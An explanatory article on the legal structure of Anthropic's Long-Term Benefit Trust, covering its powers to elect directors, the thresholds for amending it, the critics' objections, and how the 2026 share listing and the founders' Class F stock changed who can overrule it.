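Anthropic justified the Trust by pointing to a gap in PBC law. Directors of a PBC may weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic expected AI to bring very large harms and benefits to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over them, and it wanted a majority of its directors to answer to someone besides investors. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary business. Its example of a proper concern for the Trust was whether management had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

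*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, described the trust's unusual legal form in October 2023. Morley teaches law at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three advised Anthropic on the design, so they knew it well and had reason to present it favorably. In most trusts, the trustees manage property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, whose trustees pursue an aim and have no such beneficiaries.

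The Trust has the same aim as the company. Its trustees must see that Anthropic balances investors' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's foundation has a stricter instruction, to pursue only the mission. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic's trustees never have to ignore investors' interests and could always favor investors. The Trust is also not a charity, so it lacks the attorney general oversight that gave California and Delaware their leverage over OpenAI.

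Anthropic has reworded the mission itself once. Willison (2026) compared the versions of the charter that the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the company's stated benefit was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later version up to 2024, it was the long-term benefit of humanity.

The Trust acts through Class T stock, which only it can hold. Fried and Reiter found that under the charter in force in early 2026, this stock earned no dividends and no payment if the company were wound up. The Trust had 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops. The number of shares doesn't affect the Trust's power, which attaches to the class.

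There are five places for trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair;
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute;
- Kanika Bahl, head of the global health nonprofit Evidence Action;
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety;
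- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity group Effective Ventures US.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

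### Board seats and notice of major actions

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It started with one of five seats, and time limits and fundraising milestones determined when it got more. Fried and Reiter say the second seat was due in May 2026 or when the company had raised $5 billion, whichever came first. The third seat, which made a majority, was due eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, or on May 24, 2027, at the latest. A reader quoted the clause on the third seat in the LessWrong discussion of Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

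Anthropic raised money so quickly that the milestones overtook the calendar:

| From | Seats the Trust could elect |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 of 5 |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 |
| February 2026 | 4 of 7 |

The 2024 dates come from Stein-Perlman's reading of the charter, and the last date comes from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Trust gained the right to a majority two and a half years before the deadline. The move to seven seats complied with a rule that, without the Trust's consent, the company can enlarge the board only if the Trust elects at least half of the new directors. The Trust got one of the two added seats, the minimum the rule requires, and kept its majority by a single seat.

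The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions. Under the 2024 version, the company had to notify it five days before a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the voting power. Stein-Perlman thought 2% would have been a better threshold, though he did not know how much of a burden that would be for the company. By September 2026, according to loops, the company also had to give notice of the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

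Fried and Reiter found no general right for the Trust to block a transaction, although their comparison table contradicts their text by listing a Trust veto over changes to Anthropic's public benefit. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could stop company decisions. The two accounts are consistent if the Trust acts through the board. Five days' notice gives the trustees time to alert the directors they elected, who can vote a deal down if they agree with the trustees and have enough votes.

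For a time, the Trust's directors could not pass some proposals on their own. The charter that Fried and Reiter read had a clause, absent from the 2023 version, covering matters listed in a then-unpublished investors' rights agreement. On those matters the board could need either the vote of the director elected by preferred stockholders, who are mainly outside investors, or the votes of at least 61% of serving directors. Three directors out of five is 60% and four out of seven is 57%, so the Trust's directors could not reach the threshold without at least one colleague, though they could still vote a proposal down. It is unclear whether the list included anything as important as dismissing the chief executive. The clause was gone from the charter by September 2026, according to loops, who thought the separate agreement probably still gave the investors' director some special powers.

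### Three ways to amend the Trust

The trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company share one set of procedures for changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. Morley and colleagues listed three:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree on the change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree on it. This route was open only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
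3. A supermajority of the stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees' consent.

Under the first two routes, nobody can weaken the Trust without its consent. The second was the easiest to use while the structure was new, but it closed in November 2024, when the Trust gained the right to its third board seat. The lawyers did not explain the cut-off, but the obvious reason is that without it, the trustees could later have rewritten their own powers with the agreement of a board they had mostly chosen, and stockholders would have had no say.

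The third is the contentious one. Morley and colleagues described it as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" that protects stockholders' interests. Anthropic gave a slightly different reason, writing that the structure was an experiment and that designers rarely get something like this right on the first try. It had to make the Trust hard to evade when the stakes were high but still possible to repair. Anthropic expected most adjustments to go through the trustees and kept the stockholders' power as a backup.

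Both accounts say that the required supermajority would grow over time, because the company would have less need to revise the Trust as it gained experience with it, and because a firm commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. Neither gives a figure for the supermajority.

### The thresholds in the charter

Stein-Perlman found numbers in June 2024, when he bought the charter and its earlier versions from the state of Delaware. He published the key passage on his blog, in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter of that time had a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders had to meet before the company could amend the provisions on Class T stock. They could reach it in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to a majority:

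| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **By group, all three needed** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| **Or by a single count** | | |
| All shares entitled to vote generally | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which has a prior claim on the proceeds if someone acquires the company. The March 2025 version of the charter kept the same figures.

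The 85% is a share of voting power, which can differ a good deal from a share of the company's value. The count excludes non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own Class T stock. It includes every other outstanding share with a general vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The only common stock included in the count by group is the founders', so ordinary employees, if they hold voting shares, can influence the outcome only in the single count.

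Stockholders could not use either method alone. Changing the charter's provisions on the Trust also required the votes of at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three directors, a change would need at least two of their votes. If the rule carried over to a board of seven, a change would need six votes, including at least three from the Trust's four directors. Stein-Perlman concluded that the charter would protect the Trust well once the Trust had elected a majority of the board, but that this did not settle what stockholders could do through the trust agreement.

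### How large a block could stop a change

At an 85% threshold, anyone with more than 15% of the voting power can block a change. How large a stake in the company that requires depends on how many shares have no vote.

Zinner reports that after the listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it non-voting. If Anthropic had 1,000 shares, Amazon would hold 146 and Google 134. If the other 720 shares had one vote each, a change would need 612 votes, so holders of 109 shares, or about 11% of the company, could block it. If Amazon and Google could also vote, a change would need 850 votes, and blocking it would take 151 shares.

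That difference could decide whether the founders had a veto. Fried and Reiter cite a press estimate from February 2026 that each of the seven co-founders held about $7 billion of a company valued at $380 billion. Their combined stake was roughly 13%, or 129 of the 1,000 shares. The founders could have blocked a change on their own, but only because their largest business partners had no vote. The stake figures date from different months, and the listing enlarged Amazon's stake by converting its notes into shares, so the example illustrates the rule rather than reconstructing a real vote. More non-voting shares would strengthen the founders' block, while new voting shares would dilute it.

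The partners' lack of votes also limits their power over the Trust. If their shares carried votes, Amazon and Google together could have blocked any change in the example, or supplied almost a third of the votes needed to pass one. Both sell Anthropic computing power, so they might have wanted the company to grow faster than cautious directors would allow. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for the listing, describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as mainly strategic business partners. These shares generally gain a vote if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a large sale would increase the total number of votes.

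Counting votes by group gave the founders a second safeguard, because investors could not amend the Trust this way without them. From November 2025, such an amendment needed the support of 75% of the founders' voting stock. If the seven founders held equal stakes, six would have had to agree, so any two could have blocked it. Before then, four would have been enough.

Before the listing, outside investors probably could not have amended the charter against the Trust if the founders had all opposed the change. The Trust was more exposed to an agreement between founders and investors, who together could have met the stockholder thresholds. The remaining barrier in the charter would then have been the directors whom the Trust had elected. The special Class F share that the founders received at the listing has since changed their voting power.

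### What critics said, and the replies

Stein-Perlman criticized the Trust in an earlier AI Lab Watch post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He accepted that the Trust might give Anthropic strong independent oversight, but complained that outsiders could not tell. What the company had disclosed was equally consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. He objected to this secrecy, but he did not want the Trust to have as much power as possible. He thought some other group should perhaps have power over it, in case it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

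He first objected that the trust agreement was unpublished. He could hardly imagine how publishing it would harm Anthropic much unless the terms were weak, and he suggested as a compromise that an auditor read it and report. Anthropic did not publish the agreement until October 2026, when it filed for its listing. Its earlier silence is not very strong evidence that the terms were weak, since companies keep many agreements private by habit, but the secrecy did keep important details from outsiders. Even with help from people familiar with Anthropic's history, Fried and Reiter still had to describe the stockholder supermajority as "unspecified" in May 2026.

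Stein-Perlman's second concern was the override. He worried that a few profit-seeking investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to reach a supermajority easily. He also argued that the power could matter even if it were never used, because trustees who know that stockholders can remove them may avoid provoking them.

Non-voting stock answers the first half of that objection. Stein-Perlman later tried to work out who held which shares and wrote in a comment that he tentatively found the charter's thresholds very reasonable, though public information did not allow an exact count.

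On the second half, Fried and Reiter agree with him about the effect and welcome it. They call the override a "kill switch" and expect fear of it to keep the Trust's directors from acting unreasonably. Their example of what can go wrong is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board with power over its social mission. That board clashed with the parent company, Unilever, cost investors money and failed in its own aim. Fried and Reiter doubt that a supermajority of investors would remove the trustees when humanity was in real danger, since investors would also want to avoid the danger and would fear public criticism or government intervention. They argue that investors are most likely to use the override when directors behave badly and few people would object to their removal.

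This defense works best when everyone can see the danger, but the Trust is most needed when its directors believe a model is dangerous, investors think the evidence is thin, and delay would be very expensive. Investors could then sincerely regard the directors as unreasonable. Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes the Trust more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether doing too little or too much would be worse for society.

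Stein-Perlman's third worry was enforcement. Morley and colleagues had written that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. To Stein-Perlman, that sounded like a way for investors to subvert the Trust. The lawyers' account suggests a more ordinary reason for the enforcement clause: a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue a trustee who breaks its rules, and Delaware's statute allows the agreement to name someone else who can. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman later reported an independent person's view that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He called this good news, though he had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious.

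The reply removes the suspicion of a hidden override but leaves an imbalance, because only the company the trustees oversee and its investors can sue them for neglecting the purpose. Since the purpose includes stockholders' returns, an investor could sue the trustees for being too cautious, but a member of the public could not sue them for being too passive. How often that would matter depends on how much freedom a court would allow trustees whose job is to balance competing interests.

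### The Trust's record of appointments

The fourth complaint was that the Trust used its power too slowly, and the evidence mostly supports it. The 2023 plan was for the Trust to elect a director that fall, but its first choice, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, was not announced until May 2024. By then two trustees had left, Matheny in December 2023 and Christiano, whom OpenAI's foundation has since made a director, in April 2024. Stein-Perlman noted that the remaining trustees had not replaced either of them or filled a vacant board seat.

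The Trust later elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, and Shah thanked them for their work on appointing directors "like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings". His wording does not rule out others, but by then the Trust had held the right to elect three directors for fourteen months. The same announcement introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. Fried and Reiter list Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine as the three trustees at that time, though the Trust was designed for five.

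Appointments came faster as the listing approached. Anthropic (2026) announced on July 9 that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had become a trustee. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). But Zinner reports that one of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, which implies that at least one of the other trustees had left.

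The published accounts of the board conflict. Both Fried and Reiter, as of April 2026, and loops, as of October 7, identify Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, as the Trust's choices. They disagree about two other people:

| | Fried and Reiter, April 2026 | loops, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected by the Trust | Daniela Amodei, Hastings, Kreps, Narasimhan | Chris Liddell, Hastings, Narasimhan, one vacancy |
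| Elected by common stockholders | Dario Amodei, Liddell | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Elected by preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi | Yasmin Razavi |

The difference matters because Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so a Trust that used one of its four seats for her would have given up much of the independence the seat was meant to provide. Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell when it announced his appointment, and loops inferred this by elimination. The inference is sound only if both Amodeis hold common stockholders' seats, which is the point in dispute. Who held which seat may also have changed between April and October.

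Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, loops thought, and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7. That left six directors on either list, three of them elected by the Trust. So for about five months before the listing, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had elected only half of it. The charter lets the chief executive break a tie if he is a director without a conflict in the matter, so Dario Amodei would have decided a vote split evenly between the Trust's directors and the rest.

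None of this proves that the Trust was weak by design. Directors of this standing without conflicts are hard to find, and nothing on the public record shows that anyone stopped the trustees from filling a seat. But a power to elect directors has no effect while seats are empty, and the trustees were responsible for the delays. The rest of the explanation may be an unpublished voting agreement. As loops noticed, the charter implied that the Trust had signed one, which could have bound it to choose directors in certain ways.

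### Where the override sat

By the fall of 2026, people were describing the stockholders' power over the Trust on the basis of different documents:

| Document | Account | Power to change the Trust without the trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement, unpublished | Morley and colleagues, 2023 | A stockholder supermajority that rises over time, no figure |
| Charter of mid-2024 | AI Lab Watch | 75% of voting power, later 85%, or three groups of holders, with 75% of directors in either case |
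| Charter of early 2026 | Fried and Reiter | No figure; they rely on the lawyers' article |
| Charter of September 2026 | loops | None |

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that holders of 85% of the voting power could remove the Trust. In October, loops read the charter, which Anthropic had amended in September to prepare for the listing, and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The closest provision allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of both the Trust and a supermajority of several classes. From this, loops inferred that the power to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

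Stein-Perlman had run into the same puzzle two years earlier. In a footnote to his AI Lab Watch post on the 2024 charter, he observed that the Class T stock seemed to last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that the company could not take away the holder's powers before then. He thought this reading "seems crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood the document, and set it aside. He also found it odd that the company had described a power to act without the trustees when the charter required the votes of 75% of the board, and he wondered whether Anthropic had meant the trust agreement. It is now more likely that he had understood the charter correctly, because loops reached much the same reading from a later version.

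Under Delaware law, a charter amendment ordinarily starts with a proposal from the board, so stockholders acting alone could not have used the charter to take away the powers of a Trust that had elected most of the directors. An override that worked without the trustees' consent would have to change the Trust itself, for example by rewriting the trust agreement to replace the trustees. The Class T stock would keep all of its rights, and the new trustees would use them to replace the directors.

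The Financial Times figure matches the charter's single count from November 2025 onward, but neither charter let holders of 85% of the voting power make amendments without a board vote. The report could be right only if the trust agreement contained the same number and didn't require a board vote. The lawyers' statement that all the documents share one set of procedures made that plausible, but it was still an inference until October 26, 2026, nineteen days after loops's post. Anthropic filed the trust agreement that day as one of 33 exhibits to its registration statement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

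## Anthropic's share listing: who can overrule the Trust now

The trust agreement became public as part of Anthropic's plan to list its shares, which changed the balance of power around the Trust. Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1, 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and published its prospectus on October 26. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, at an offer price of $83. The Trust kept the right to elect most of the board, but the seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on nearly everything else, and employees gained a vote on a few matters. One of the Trust's board seats also now comes with conditions. Because the Trust's majority is a single seat, those conditions largely determine who can overrule it.

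### A founders' vote added before the listing

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company, late in its preparations to list, was asking shareholders to approve a class of shares that would give Dario Amodei and six co-founders collective control of most corporate votes. The plan was modeled on Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founders hold a share class designed to keep their combined vote near half. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), published on September 25, added that employees would get special stock to break ties on some issues.

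The listing is a more obvious cause of the plan than OpenAI's final terms, although those had been public for eleven months by then and could have influenced it. While Anthropic was private, the founders could probably block a change to the Trust with their ordinary shares. Once the public could buy voting shares, each new issue of stock would weaken that protection. OpenAI's settlement also gave its founders no comparable power.

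The Trust's own stock predates OpenAI's terms by more than two years, so only OpenAI could have copied the other company's idea of a share class that elects directors. There is no evidence that it did.

### Five classes of common stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
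| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, one share | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders, one share | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of all other directors | No |
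| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N stock is for investors who have a financial stake but no ordinary vote, whereas OpenAI's Class N stock gives its foundation control of the board. Rijo reports that one of the exhibits caps Amazon's stake at 12%, though Amazon held 14.6% after the listing. If both figures are right, the cap excludes some of what Amazon owns.

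The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Issuing more Class A stock spreads the same 49.9% of the voting power over more shares and does not change the founders' 50.1%.

The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic but hold roughly 57% of the general vote. Lichtenberg puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic set aside for its Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of the company without votes, so the founders' shares are some 15% of Class A. This adds about 7 points to Class F's 50.1% of the vote. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

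The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. That would reduce their combined ownership to about 2%, but Class F would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in that vote. The founders can therefore donate their wealth without giving up control of the company, but this also removes the usual reason to trust a controlling stockholder, which is that a bad decision costs that person a lot of money.

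If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on a position, their Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. Suppose three founders favor a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favor, 60% of the Class F votes are too, and the proposal passes because of the votes of the other stockholders, including public investors.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the seven members of Founder LLC as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic told the news site TNW that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

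### Who elects the seven directors

The board has seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them. The general vote now decides the other three, and the founders have a majority of it. The names below are those that loops gave on October 7, and Fried and Reiter's earlier list assigned some of them to different electors:

| Director | Elector before the listing | Elector for the seat now |
|---|---|---|
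| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei, president and board chair | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | General vote |
| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vacant on October 7 | The Trust | The Trust |

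Outside investors lost the most in this change. As preferred stockholders, they could choose a director without the founders' agreement, and now they cannot choose any. Together, the Trust and the founders can elect the whole board. If the founders stay united and the Trust fills its seats, the Trust will have chosen four directors and the founders three.

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, attributes this status to the Trust's power over the board, whereas SpaceX has it because Elon Musk holds most of the votes. The status exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating and corporate governance committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. So the Trust's control of the board has allowed a founder to join the committee that helps decide who sits on the board.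 This matters more because the committee also seems to have power over one of the Trust's seats.

### The seat with conditions

Sharma (2026), in the opinion article *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the proposed charter gives the Trust the right to elect a board majority "with additional approval requirements for one seat". Sharma, a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk, does not specify the requirements. As reported elsewhere, the nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for a designated director, or the Trust's removal of that director without cause, and send the dispute to a vote of employees. That fits the tie-breaking role that Business Standard described in September, and the conclusion in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust.

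One seat can decide a board vote. Suppose the board is considering whether to release a powerful new model. The three directors elected by the founders and the designated director are in favor, while the Trust's other three directors want more testing, so the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trustees believe the designated director has stopped taking the risks seriously and want a replacement.

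1. The Trust uses its Class T share to remove the director. If it were removing any of its other three directors, the matter would end there.
2. The designated director has broken no duty, so the removal is without cause. In corporate law, cause usually means serious misconduct or incapacity, and a disagreement over policy does not qualify. The nominating committee can therefore refuse the removal.
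3. Employees vote on the dispute with their Class E stock. If they support the committee, the director stays and the release goes ahead.
4. If they support the Trust, the director leaves and the Trust names a successor. The committee can refuse that choice too, which would send a second dispute to the employees.

The Trust might win the vote to remove the director and still fail to stop the release. With that seat empty, the board would split three to three. If the chief executive's tie-breaking vote still applied after the listing, Dario Amodei would decide until the Trust filled the seat. A committee that opposed the Trust could gain time by contesting its candidate.

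Changing the committee's membership would not be easy either. A board normally appoints its committees by majority vote, and in this example the designated director has sided with the founders' three directors, leaving the Trust's other directors in the minority. The Trust is therefore weakest when it most needs to act, after the designated director has stopped agreeing with it.

The founders cannot remove any of the Trust's directors through the general vote, and if the designated director agrees with the Trust's other three, the founders' directors are outvoted. The reported rule lets the founders defend a sympathetic director or block an unsympathetic candidate, but only if most employees agree. Mowshowitz's summary is right in effect, although the power covers one seat, not the Trust as a whole.

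In judging such a dispute, Anthropic's employees would know more about the models than stockholders do, and many would probably care about safety. But they work for the founders, and those who own ordinary shares would lose money if a delay pushed the price down. Stokel-Walker recalls that a revolt by OpenAI's employees, together with pressure from investors, preceded Sam Altman's return in 2023. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote in a similar dispute, so a board would know in advance when their opinion would count and on what question.

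### Enforcing the trust agreement, and amending it

Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit, so outsiders can see how large a stake a stockholder needs to enforce it in court. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. Those shares exclude the trustees' shares and the founders' Class F share. The trustees, the company and the holder of Class F have their own enforcement rights.

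Ten percent of Anthropic's Class A stock would have cost about $90 billion at the offer price, on the rough share count above, and someone who bought in the listing could not qualify before November 2027. Stockholders need only $2 million worth of shares to sue over a listed PBC's duty to balance its interests. An investor of ordinary size can therefore sue Anthropic's directors for ignoring the public benefit, but not its trustees. Few groups of outside investors could assemble 10% and hold it through years of litigation, so in practice the power to enforce the agreement belongs to the people it governs and to the founders.

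The vote needed to amend the agreement is less clear than the vote needed to enforce it. Before the listing, the Financial Times reported that holders of 85% of the voting power could remove the Trust. The meaning of that threshold now depends on whether the count includes Class F.

If the count includes Class F, nobody can meet an 85% threshold without the founders, because all other stockholders together have less than 49.9%. The founders could meet it with about 70% of Class A, counting their own shares. Fortune reported in June that Jesse Fried argued in a paper that Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's because investors can end the Trust. With Class F included, investors could do so only with the founders' support.

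If the count excludes Class F, as the enforcement rule does, the threshold would be 85% of Class A. The founders own about 15% of that class, which is about what they would need to block a vote. If they gave away most of those shares, they would fall well below that level unless they kept voting the donated stock, as Dario Amodei does for the two charities. Other holders would still struggle to reach 85% if not voting counts as voting no, as it did under the earlier charter.

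The founders cannot use their Class F majority to rewrite the charter on their own either. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the Trust elects most of the board. The Trust could also use its separate class vote to block an amendment that stripped Class T of its power over directors. Dropping Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would likewise require both groups to agree, because the Trust's directors could decline to propose it and the founders could vote it down.

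### After the founders, or after the Trust

The Class F share goes away if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Until then, it keeps its full 50.1% of the vote even as founders leave. If only three remained, two would be a majority and could together decide every general stockholder vote. Those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister.

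When Class F ends, the general vote passes to Class A and the board changes to staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards in favor of electing all directors annually, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders. Directors on a staggered board are also harder to remove, because Delaware law ordinarily lets stockholders remove them only for cause.

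Staggered terms are mainly a defense against takeovers, since a hostile buyer might win only one or two seats in the first year and have to wait for the rest. While the Trust exists, that defense is almost redundant, because even a buyer who won all three seats outside the Trust's control would have only three of seven votes. Class T has no expiration date, so the Trust would be the strongest body in the company once the founders left. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. It would then matter a great deal whether the committee kept its power over the designated seat after Class F ended, since no founder majority would support the committee.

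Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock passing to someone who is not bound by its mission. According to KSL, the company's rules would still require directors to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Anthropic says its aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This fallback protects much less than the Trust does, because a new holder of Class T could choose directors who give the public benefit little weight against other interests. Staggered terms could slow that holder down if they applied to the Class T seats and the holder could not remove directors at will.

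According to loops's reading of the September charter, nobody could convert the Class T stock without the Trust's consent, so the likelier danger is a change of trustees. New trustees who cared little about the mission would hold the same share and the same powers without any transfer.

### Who can hold back a model

Trustees advise Anthropic and choose directors, but the Trust has no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. Popular AI notes that the prospectus states this explicitly. Trustees do not approve what Claude refuses to answer or which customers may use it.

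Management mostly runs Anthropic's release process. Before each release, its Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom loops lists on the Trust's side of the board. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessments and the plans based on them are adequate.

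The policy gives the Trust one direct power over releases. Sharma reports that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the danger other companies' AI already poses. A company under competitive pressure is likely to make that argument often, so this approval could be the Trust's most useful power in a dispute. But a company policy is easier to change than a charter. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more general power to halt a release, and an agreement with the attorneys general protects that power.

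Sharma advises investors to ask who can pause a release, whether the company could afford the pause, and what happens to executives who ignore it. Anthropic is in a strong position to afford one. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. One delayed model would probably cost far less than that, and Anthropic could cover even the loss of a full quarter's revenue with a small part of its cash.

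Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash, however. Mowshowitz puts its promised spending on computing at about $800 billion, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Rijo found that Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google then invested about $10 billion by buying stock around the listing, which left another $10 billion that Anthropic could request under the agreement, according to Zinner. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock on November 20. These arrangements give no supplier a veto over the Trust, but some of Anthropic's most important partners now gain from its rapid growth as sellers, lenders and shareholders at once. A slower pace would therefore strain Anthropic's financing and computing commitments as well as its share price.

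### The company's case and its critics

Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that the Trust helps the company balance its obligations as a public benefit corporation. The founders' vote prevents investors from replacing management or selling the company for quicker returns, and the Trust's directors are supposed to prevent the founders from putting quicker returns ahead of the mission themselves. A sale would need the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so the Trust's directors and the founders could each block it.

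Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explains the reason for such protection in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story. When Musk bid for Twitter, its directors might have thought him the wrong owner for a public forum, but his price was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. A public benefit charter lets directors consider more than the price. Anthropic's founders could also vote a sale down without giving a reason.

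Founder control has also become common among companies that go public. In 2025, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. These averages don't show that the share structure caused the difference, because the founders who can insist on special shares are usually those whose companies investors want most. They do suggest that investors willingly accept the arrangement. Anthropic is unusual in adding a body that can outvote the founders on the board.

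Critics doubt that either group will put the mission first when it costs money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come then. She said, for example, that Anthropic could be tempted to relax its guardrails to compete with freely available Chinese models that answer questions American companies now refuse. She also pointed to Silicon Valley's habit of believing that its products are good for humanity. Directors who share that belief could approve almost anything and sincerely think it served the public benefit.

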